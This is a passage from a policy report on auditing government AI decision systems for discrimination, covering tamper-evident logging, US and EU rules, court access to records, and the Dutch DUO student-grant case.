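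It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one character changes the code. A good hash function makes it impractical to recover the file from the code, or to find a second file with the same code.

A toy version shows how this works. Suppose the agency writes each decision as a three-digit number: the score, followed by 1 if it reviewed the claim and 0 if it didn't. Each new code depends on the latest record and on the code before it:

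new code = remainder when (31 × previous code + record) is divided by 997.

| Claim | Record | Calculation | Code |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Score 74, reviewed | 741 | 31 × 0 + 741 = 741 | 741 |
| Score 72, not reviewed | 720 | 31 × 741 + 720 = 23,691 | 760 |
| Score 81, reviewed | 811 | 31 × 760 + 811 = 24,371 | 443 |

That evening the agency sends the last code, 443, to the audit office. Months later, somebody changes the second claimant's score from 72 to 62 to hide that an official let the claimant off despite a score above the cut-off. When an auditor recalculates the codes from the altered log, the second becomes 660 and the third becomes 334, which doesn't match the 443 that the audit office holds.

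A forger could beat this toy version by also changing the third record to 920, which brings the last code back to 443. Real hash functions make such a repair impractical. The widely used SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, far too many to search. If mathematicians find a weakness in a hash function, the agency can recalculate the whole log's codes with a stronger function, as long as it lodges the new codes before anyone can exploit the weakness.

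### Showing which system the agency used

Hashes can also fix the AI system in advance. Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), describe how an agency could demonstrate "procedural regularity", which means that it announces a rule beforehand and applies it consistently in every case. The agency can keep parts of the rule secret if it lodges a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

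commitment = hash(model, instructions, cut-off, random number).

The agency files this hash before it starts using the system. An auditor who later receives the four items can recalculate the hash. If it matches the one on file, nobody has changed the items since. The random number stops outsiders from working out the other items by testing guesses against the hash. If the agency hashed the cut-off alone, a fraudster could find it by hashing every whole number from 1 to 100 and seeing which one matched.

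A match proves that the agency had this system on that date, but not that the agency used it. To check that, the auditor reruns a random sample of logged claims through the committed system and compares the scores with those in the log. If 1% of the logged scores differed from the committed system's, the chance that 300 sampled claims would all match is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

This works best for a scoring model that the agency owns. A supplier of a commercial language model will rarely hand it over, and the model may answer the same question differently each time. With such a model, the agency can commit only to its instructions, settings and the version name, but it can keep every answer. It can also submit the same test files every week to check whether the supplier has changed the model without saying so. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes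 that government contracts often forbid suppliers to retain data, so the agency's log may be the only copy.

Some researchers would let outsiders check a system without seeing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes logs built from commitments and such proofs, which would let the public confirm that an agency made all its decisions under the same policy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes records that nobody can back-date and that the public can audit even when the rules are secret. But the proofs take a lot of computing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a system for proving facts about how a developer trained a model, but its designers had not yet extended it beyond logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. Ordinary hashes and commitments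 need much less computing, and they are enough if the agency lets a trusted auditor see the system.

Commitments can also stop an agency from redrawing its random control sample until it gets one it likes. The agency lodges a hash of its list of claims and of a secret number, then waits for a number it can't control, such as the next national lottery result. Once it has that number, it hashes each claim number together with the secret number and the lottery result, and examines the claims whose hashes fall in the lowest 5% of the range of possible values. Claimants can't predict the draw without the secret number, but the auditor can repeat it exactly.

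### Decisions that never reach the log

Hashing can reveal later changes to a log, but it can't show that the entries were true or complete when they were made. An official who pursues a claimant out of dislike can still enter "payroll mismatch" as the reason, and a manager can tell staff in person which flags to ignore. The agency can also open a case by hand, or run a second copy of the system and log only the answers it prefers.

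Auditors can catch some unlogged reviews by comparing the log with records that the agency has less control over. Suppose the agency's postal contractor delivered letters about 8,300 reviews, but the log contains only 8,000. The auditor should find out what prompted the other 300 and whether most of them concerned one group. Rules could also require the agency to give each claimant a record number when it opens a review, so that anyone whose number is missing from the log can complain.

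Applying a rule consistently doesn't make it fair. An agency that committed to a biased rule in advance and applied it consistently to everyone would pass every check of procedural regularity. Kroll and colleagues present such checks as a basis for investigating whether a system discriminates.

### European rules on logging

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than American rules to requiring such a log. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months.

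These duties don't yet apply to agencies that score benefit claims. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force in July 2026, moved the start date for the Act's list of high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless their design changed significantly before then.

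The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits. It probably leaves out most systems that choose tax returns for audit, since the Act's preamble excludes the administrative work of tax authorities from the law-enforcement category. A tool that checks organisations' invoices, like the one planned for American housing grants, would probably be left out too, because the entry on benefits covers only individuals.

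An agency that fully complied with the EU AI Act might still not have enough data for an audit. The Act specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. For other systems, Article 12 sets out the purposes of logging, such as identifying risks. The required logs cover events in the AI system, so an agency could comply without recording an official's reasons or how closely an examiner looked at a case.

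Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The tenant's claim received its score on 3 March and the tribunal ruled on 20 October, so an agency with a six-month limit could have deleted the entry before the appeal ended. Research takes even longer. The 2024 study of racial disparities in American tax audits used returns from 2010 to 2014.

### American rules on high-impact AI

The main federal rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It replaced one from the Biden administration. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both to the same decade of advocacy by campaigners, companies and academics.

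Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. AI that detects fraud in government services or assesses individuals' risk for law enforcement normally counts. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the quality of the data, any information in it about legally protected groups, and possible effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review it. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

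None of this is a log of individual decisions. OMB asks agencies to make their monitoring traceable "where possible", and elsewhere defines traceability as the ability to track and audit datasets. An agency could meet every requirement and still be unable to tell an auditor what score a particular claimant received.

Agencies can also avoid some of the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of them, though the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. Small, short pilots are exempt. A system that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI, so the Dutch student-grant profile, which assigned fixed points for three variables, would not have been covered. Human oversight doesn't automatically exempt a system, but an agency can still argue that an official's judgement, not the score, is the principal basis for each decision. Agencies report their compliance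 to OMB, which has itself been working on AI tools to keep grants in line with the president's agenda.

Most agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. An auditor can learn from an inventory that a system exists, but inventories are incomplete. The housing department's inventory had no entry matching its grant-review tool shortly before the tool's planned launch. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to report publicly or still in research and development. The remaining 61, fewer than half, match the number that FedScoop found for the IRS in the Treasury's public inventory.

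### Missing assessments at the IRS

In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax published *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which examined how the IRS was carrying out the memorandum. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

The inspector general also looked for evidence that staff had checked the data behind these systems. According to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, only one of the five cases examined had documents describing the checks. IRS managers said staff had completed the checks, but acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve their decisions about risk. The inspector general found that managers had not made documentation a priority.

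For four of the five cases, an auditor would have had to take the managers' word that anyone had tested the data. Five cases are too few to draw conclusions about hundreds, and missing paperwork doesn't mean that a system is biased. The IRS said it had since adopted standard procedures for these data checks. It also promised that by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline, it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use.

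The Agriculture Department also missed the April deadline for its critical AI systems, and its inspector general found that it had put adopting AI ahead of security and governance, according to MeriTalk. The inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommended that the department keep its inventory up to date and assess the risks of AI tools before allowing them on its network.

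Forethought proposes going further than the memorandum by requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use and making those logs federal records, which agencies could not lawfully destroy at will.

### Cost, privacy and evasion

Storing a log is cheap. At 20 kilobytes per record, a log of all 148 million American tax returns for 2014 would take up about three terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Staff time costs more, but recording the reason for each of the fair agency's 8,000 reviews would take only about 133 hours at a minute each. The largest expense is likely to be adapting old software that overwrites its data. An agency that can't afford the full log could start by recording the score, decision and outcome for every case, and keeping complete inputs for a random tenth. Auditors could then run most of the statistical tests on the whole pool and do reruns on the sample.

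Privacy is a more serious objection, because the log would contain detailed information about many people the agency never suspected, and a thief or hostile official could misuse it. The agency already has most of this information, but collecting it in one place makes it easier to steal. Encryption and a record of everyone who opens a file would reduce the danger.

The agency should also delete records after a fixed period. It can do this with append-only storage if it builds the chain of codes from a hash of each record instead of the record itself. It can then destroy the record and keep the hash, and an auditor can still check the rest of the chain. Each record needs a random number, as a commitment does, or someone could identify a deleted record by guessing its contents.

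Testing for bias may also require sensitive data such as ethnicity, whose use European data-protection law restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments widened the legal basis for using such data to detect some kinds of bias, which should make audits easier.

Agencies also worry about helping people to evade the rules. A claimant who knew the inputs and the cut-off could tailor a claim to score just below it. That is a good reason not to publish the model, but an agency can keep a log without publishing it, and a commitment reveals nothing about the system. A random control sample also leaves the claimant with some chance of a review at any score. Karanicolas argues that agencies should withhold information only if its release would clearly harm enforcement and that harm outweighs the public interest in knowing. That test would rarely justify withholding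 an inventory entry stating that an agency scores benefit claims.

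## Who can see the records, and what their release has shown

Outsiders can't check even a complete log unless they have access to it. People under investigation, who have the strongest reason to ask for an agency's records, often have the least right to see them. Officials who can demand the records may never check them for discrimination.

### Ways to get records without going to court

Inspectors general and audit offices usually have the widest access. They can read case files, standing instructions and emails, and question staff without first showing that anything is wrong. The Treasury's inspector general used this access to determine how IRS staff had singled out applications for tax-exempt status by the applicants' names. In Sweden, journalists got the social insurance agency's data from its supervisory body after the agency refused to release it.

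An oversight office's findings depend on what it sets out to examine. The inspector general's first report on the IRS concentrated on the agency's use of names associated with the Tea Party to select groups for scrutiny. A fuller account of the terms it used for left-leaning groups took another four years. An American president can also dismiss an inspector general. GAO has better protection because it answers to Congress, but it can only recommend changes.

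Researchers who work inside an agency can use individual records that the agency could never publish. The study of racial disparities in tax audits needed confidential returns from the whole country, so nobody outside the agency could have done it. But the agency decides whom to admit and which questions they may study, so it can refuse a study if it expects the answer to be embarrassing. It would help if the agency agreed in writing, before anyone has seen the results, that the researchers may publish whatever they find.

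If a law requires agencies to publish data, nobody needs permission to examine it. California's law on recording police stops made it possible to test 56 police agencies at once. But legislators decide in advance which fields such a law covers, and a law about stops does not produce a count of the drivers police let pass. A similar law for benefits agencies could avoid this gap by requiring them to publish the number of claims, reviews and violations for each group at each level of risk score.

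Some governments publish descriptions of their AI systems instead. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, note that a British transparency standard asks public bodies to explain who owns a system, what it is for and what data it uses. Such a description doesn't show whom the system selected. Ragnedda and Ruiu also propose that agencies' contracts with suppliers guarantee access, including access to change logs and independent testing. That would stop a supplier from later refusing an audit by claiming that its model is a trade secret.

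Freedom-of-information requests work better for documents such as contracts or instructions to a language model than for case files. Agencies can usually withhold records that would invade someone's privacy or reveal how investigators work, but these documents don't name taxpayers. A campaign group used such a request to learn which IRS employees were working at the FBI's centre on domestic terrorism. Requesters have to know roughly what exists, which is difficult when an agency leaves a system out of its public inventory.

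Whistleblowers can reveal what isn't in the logs, such as a spoken order to ignore flags against one group. They also take large risks. IRS employees who disclose tax returns without authority commit a crime, although the law lets them take evidence of misconduct to the congressional tax committees. A single employee has rarely seen enough cases to know how the agency treated everyone else, so an auditor should use a tip mainly to decide which records to request.

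### The trap for criminal defendants

The remaining route is a court order. People who sue an agency can usually demand relevant documents once a judge lets the claim proceed. The lawsuit over the cancelled humanities grants yielded the ChatGPT prompt and sworn testimony from the officials who used it.

Criminal defendants who say the government singled them out face a much higher barrier, which the US Supreme Court set in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Federal prosecutors in California had charged a group of Black defendants with crack and firearms offences. Their lawyers showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 similar drug cases the local public defender's office had closed in 1991. The trial judge ordered the government to list three years of comparable cases, give each defendant's race and explain how it chose whom to charge. The government refused, and the judge dismissed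 the charges.

The Supreme Court sided with the government. It held that before defendants can get such records, they must produce some evidence that prosecutors declined to charge similar people of another race.

The Court had a point about the statistics, because the 24 cases included only people whom prosecutors had charged. Suppose prosecutors had picked defendants at random from everyone they could have charged. If 90% of those people were Black, all 24 defendants would be Black about 8% of the time. If 50% were Black, this would happen about once in 17 million times. The 24 cases therefore mean very little unless we know what share of the people prosecutors could have charged were Black.

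The two sides disagreed about this. One defence lawyer reported hearing from a drug treatment worker that there were as many white users and dealers as minority ones. The Court dismissed this as hearsay and cited official statistics showing that more than 90% of the people sentenced for crack trafficking in 1994 were Black. But those statistics have the selective labels problem, because they cover only people whom prosecutors had already chosen to charge.

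Defendants must produce some evidence about the people prosecutors passed over before they can see the government's files, but that evidence is mostly in those files. The Court suggested that the defendants could have looked for people of other races whom California had prosecuted and federal officers had known about but left alone. A defence lawyer can search state court records, but will struggle to find out what federal officers knew.

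The Court set a demanding standard because collecting the documents takes prosecutors away from other work and may reveal their strategy, and because judges presume that prosecutors act lawfully. Hardly anyone has met it. In a case two decades later, the government acknowledged that neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court hearing the case had ever found enough evidence to allow access to a prosecutor's decision-making.

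Defendants may do better where an agency keeps a list of everyone it could have chosen. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court struck down San Francisco's enforcement of a rule on laundries in wooden buildings. The city had refused permits to 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to 80 others in similar conditions. The Court could compare the two groups because everyone in them had applied. Tax and benefits agencies have equally complete lists, and a published table of scrutiny rates might give a defendant the initial evidence that *Armstrong* requires.

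The Court also left open whether defendants need such a comparison when prosecutors have directly admitted a discriminatory purpose. A written instruction to look harder at one religious group might count as an admission, but the Court hasn't decided that.

### A looser rule for investigators

Some appeals courts have since made it easier to get records about police and federal agents than about prosecutors. The leading cases concern "stash house" stings, in which an undercover agent invites people to rob a house full of drugs that don't exist. In the Chicago area, only six of 94 defendants in such cases were non-Hispanic whites. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for that area, held in 2015 that this evidence would not satisfy *Armstrong*, but that *Armstrong* did not fully apply to claims about how agents chose their targets.

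The Third Circuit's *United States v. Washington* (2017) adopted the same distinction for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states. Judges have long given prosecutors special protection from inquiry into their choices, but agents have less because they regularly testify and defence lawyers attack their honesty. Records of the people whom agents decided not to investigate are also unlikely to exist, and without them a defendant could not meet the *Armstrong* requirement.

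Under the Third Circuit's rule, a defendant starts with reliable statistics showing that enforcement fell more heavily on one group. The figures must be strong enough to support a reasonable inference that agents spared others and intended to discriminate, but the defendant doesn't yet have to identify anyone who was spared or prove intent. The judge can then question agents and read their manuals and targeting criteria in private. If this strengthens the claim, the judge can release relevant documents to the defence. To win, the defendant still needs clear evidence of discriminatory effect and purpose.

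This gradual approach would suit an AI system. A judge could privately read the agency's instructions to the model, or appoint an expert to run paired cases through it. Neither would require the agency to publish anything that helps people evade the rules.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also adopted a looser standard, according to Justia's *United States v. Sellers* (2018). Quimbee's *United States v. Sellers* reports that 39 of the 51 people indicted after such stings in part of the state were Black or Hispanic. Other appeals courts have applied *Armstrong* to investigators as well, so a defendant's chance of seeing the records depends partly on where they were arrested.

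Even the looser rule can be hard to satisfy. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Foster* (2025), a prisoner charged with having a sharpened piece of plexiglass claimed that prison officials enforced contraband rules by race. Of 39 inmates prosecuted only for contraband over three years, he counted 30 as Black, eight as Hispanic and one as white. The government responded that only 18% of the prison's inmates were white and that staff had to refer every such offence for prosecution. The court refused to order more records, partly because 39 cases were too few.

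That objection was the weaker one, because if prosecutions had followed the prison's racial mix, about seven of the 39 defendants would have been white, and the chance of seeing at most one would have been only about 0.4%. Judge McKee agreed with the result but gave better reasons. The 39 cases mixed weapons with drugs and mobile phones, which staff might reasonably treat differently. Only 16 involved weapons, and the chance of at most one white defendant among 16 is about 19%.

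McKee also noticed that Foster had used a website of unknown accuracy to classify seven white defendants as Hispanic from their surnames. If the prison's figure of 18% included white Hispanic inmates, the right comparison would be eight white defendants out of 39, or 21%, and there would be no gap. An auditor who uses surnames to estimate one side of a comparison has to define the groups the same way on the other side.

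### What a disparity proves in court

A court may not accept what the records show. In *United States v. Keith Moore* (2025), the defendant had the statistics but lost in the Fourth Circuit.

One night in December 2020, police in Richmond, Virginia, came across three cars with the same temporary number plate. They stopped the first two drivers and let them go. The third, Keith Moore, fled and crashed, and the officers found a gun in his car. After he was charged, his expert analysed 2,500 traffic stops that the city's police had recorded under a Virginia law similar to California's. Black drivers accounted for 77% of the stops and white drivers for 14%, although each group made up about half of the city's population. The expert concluded that Black drivers were 5.13 times as likely to be stopped as white drivers. The trial judge dismissed the charge, but the appeals court reinstated it.

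Two of the appeals court's objections are common problems with benchmark tests. The expert had no figures on who was driving in Richmond and hadn't adjusted for other influences, such as heavier patrols in areas with more crime. Comparing stops in daylight and darkness might have addressed the first objection.

The main problem was that Moore had to show why four particular officers stopped him that night, which no study of Richmond's traffic stops could have shown. The duplicate number plate gave the officers an obvious reason. The judges also said that if citywide figures were enough, courts would have to dismiss every prosecution that began with a traffic stop of a Black person in Richmond. They thought a legislative committee was better suited to a broad inquiry into the city's policing.

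Moore was challenging the officers' decision, not a policy of the police department, and Richmond's statistics could not show what had influenced that decision. Evidence about an AI system may be more useful in an individual case, because the system applies the same instructions to every file. If a paired-case test shows that a language model flags a mosque's accounts but reliably passes them when they are labelled as a church's, the label affected that mosque's case.

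Under the US Constitution, a person who proves a disparity must normally also show that a decision-maker acted at least partly because of the harm to the group, and not merely in spite of it. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the relevant intent could be that of the people whose past decisions supplied the training data, of the developers, or of the users. It warns that the requirement could leave the constitutional guarantee powerless against AI. That is a real danger when a model has learned to rely on postcode without anyone choosing it, but the warning seems too pessimistic when officials have written the bias into a prompt, since a judge can ask who wrote it and why.

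### Disparate impact after the changes of 2025 and 2026

Disparate-impact rules were meant for cases like the postcode model, because they don't require proof of intent. Bains, a civil rights lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, describes how they usually work. The claimant first shows that a practice harms one group significantly more than comparable people outside it. The organisation must then prove that the practice serves a legitimate need. If it does, the claimant can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the need with less harm to the group.

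An audit can provide evidence for that last step. In the simulations of tax audits, for example, an alternative objective brought in more money without the existing racial gap, although each tax audit cost more.

For public agencies, many of these rules were based on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Title VI therefore applies to a federally funded state benefits office but not to the IRS, and it doesn't cover discrimination by religion or politics. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules made under Title VI, which left enforcement to the federal departments that provide the funding.

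Those departments are now abandoning the rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department repealed its Title VI disparate-impact provisions that December without seeking public comment, according to Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June, removing a ban on "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect. The Department of Education (2026) followed in July, as did the health department, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

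The Department of Transportation argues that Congress banned only intentional discrimination in Title VI, so an agency can't use regulations to ban more. It also argues that the threat of liability pushes organisations to balance their results by race. The 2001 ruling gives the first argument some support, because the Supreme Court described the rules as in "considerable tension" with its earlier decisions. But the Court assumed for that case that the rules were valid and never decided the question. Bains points out that federal officials wrote the first such rule in 1964, the year the Act passed.

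Only the departments could act on a disparity without proof of intent, and they have now given up that power for race and national origin. The law firm Dorsey (2025) called the immediate effect of the Justice Department's repeal "more academic than practical", since private individuals couldn't enforce the rules anyway, but that understates the loss.

Some protection remains. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* notes that the ban on disparate impact in employment is in the statute, so an agency can't repeal it. Bains lists other statutes that still cover unjustified effects, including those on housing and credit, and some states have their own laws. Dorsey adds that courts can still weigh a disparity with other evidence of intent. The repeals don't stop an agency from measuring its own disparities. Pillsbury notes that in July 2025 the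 attorney general had advised recipients of federal money to examine the racial effects of neutral criteria.

An agency that finds a racial disparity may break the law by the way it responds. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better, and the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was unlawful discrimination. Setting a different cut-off score for each racial group would probably be harder to defend than changing the model's objective or correcting faulty data for everyone.

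### The Dutch student grants

Until May 2024, estimates of bias in the Dutch agency DUO's student-grant checks relied on surnames and informed guesses, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Then the national statistics office, which has data on where residents and their parents were born, supplied figures on group membership for more than 300,000 grant recipients.

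*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation that tests public-sector systems, used the records to follow students through each stage of the process. It compared students who had a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin. Most of its results concern 2014, when nearly 250,000 students received the grant for living away from home.

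| Stage of the process | How many times as likely, compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---:|
| The risk profile rated the student high risk | 2.0 |
| An official selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
| An official selected the student for a check, among those rated high risk | 5.5 |
| An official selected the student for a check, among those rated low risk | 1.8 |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

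The profile gave extra points to students on lower vocational courses and those who lived close to their parents. It didn't use migration background, but both traits were more common among students with a non-European background. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) stresses that vocational students as such were also more likely to be flagged.

Most of the disparity arose after the software had finished, when officials chose whom to check. They had written instructions to leave out student houses, for example, and to consider how many people lived at an address relative to its size. Skipping student houses would widen the gap if students of Dutch origin were more likely than other students to live in one. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate what caused the gap at this stage.

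The figures show a large difference in burden. The gap among students in the same risk category also suggests a double standard, but this evidence is weaker because the categories were broad and officials considered facts that weren't in the score, some of which may have predicted misuse.

Gaebler and Goel's combined test is inconclusive here because students with a non-European background appear to have had both a higher scrutiny rate and a higher hit rate than students of Dutch origin. If both ratios in the table compare shares of all grant recipients, and nearly everyone selected got a visit, they had 6.2 times as many visits per head as students of Dutch origin but only 3.0 times as many visits that found no misuse. A visit to one of them would then have been about half as likely to find no misuse. DUO had also drawn random samples in 2014 and 2017, but they were too small to show whether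 misuse differed between the groups.

Students with a non-European background filed 79–85% of the formal objections to DUO's findings, depending on the year. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin. This is some evidence that it handled objections even-handedly, but it doesn't show that the original findings were equally sound across groups, because many students with a good case may never have objected.

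The government accepted the main criticism, and the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised in March 2024. He said that officials had not used migration background as a criterion, but had used characteristics more common among students with such a background, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). Erasmus Magazine reported that he also found it worrying that nobody had evaluated the process for so long. That October, a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a process that indirectly discriminates is invalid, according to the project timeline *DUO CUB*. Nobody had to prove that DUO meant to target anyone, as an American relying on the same figures in a constitutional claim would have had to do.

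The Dutch release was fuller than the Swedish and British ones, but all three lacked data an auditor would need to establish a double standard. The Dutch release gave Algorithm Audit only totals for each group, so it couldn't compare individual students with similar files. The Swedish release lacked risk scores for its random sample, and the British release lacked a breakdown of its random sample by nationality.

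### Keeping group labels away from those who choose cases

DUO's records didn't include students' origins, which is one reason the bias went unmeasured for a decade. But recording origins would have created the same risk of misuse as the race labels in the tax study.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let suppliers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, when this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Suppliers had to show that anonymous or artificial data wouldn't be enough. They also had to restrict who could see the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. Amendments in July 2026 widened this permission, but it gives outside auditors no right to see the data, and it doesn't help if nobody has collected any.

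The Dutch solution was to leave the data on students' origins with a separate body, the statistics office. DUO had the records of whom it had checked, and Algorithm Audit received only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, for groups of more than ten people.

Rounding protects individuals but can hide discrimination against a small group. Suppose 50 members of a religious minority claim benefits at one office, which reviews 14 of them (28%) and 20% of everyone else. If the statistics office rounds 14 down to 10, the minority's rate also appears to be 20%. The statistics office should therefore add up the exact figures from many places or years before rounding them.

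Totals can also reveal individual labels if someone is allowed to ask enough questions. Suppose an official knows that only one claimant in a town was born on 3 May 1980. He asks how many claimants in the town belong to group B and is told 41. He then asks how many of them weren't born on that day and is told 40, so that claimant must belong to group B. Rounding to the nearest ten would hide this, because both answers would be 40. But if the true numbers were 45 and 44, the rounded answers would be 50 and 40, and the official would still learn the label.

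The statistics office can refuse questions that overlap too closely, or add a small random number to every answer. If it adds random numbers, it must also limit repeated questions, because someone could otherwise ask the same question a hundred times and average the answers to get close to the true figure. The random numbers hardly affect a count of 5,000 but can badly distort a count of 14, so this method has the same drawback for small groups as rounding.

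A secure research room allows a more thorough audit. Researchers analyse individual records on the data holder's computers but can't take copies away, and staff check every table before it leaves the room. A researcher with access to DUO's full files there could have compared students who had the same score, lived the same distance from their parents and shared homes of a similar size. That might have shown how much of the gap the written instructions caused. However, more people see sensitive records this way, and whoever runs the room has to decide which researchers to trust.

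These arrangements work best for characteristics that a statistics office already records, such as country of birth, but few offices know everyone's religion or political views. An independent body could survey a random sample of claimants, promise them confidentiality and link their answers to the agency's decisions. But people who think the government investigated them for their beliefs may be the least willing to state those beliefs. If they don't answer, the survey will understate how often the agency scrutinises their group.

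Paired-case tests avoid this difficulty because the auditor doesn't need to know what any real claimant believes. However, they test only the software, not the officials.
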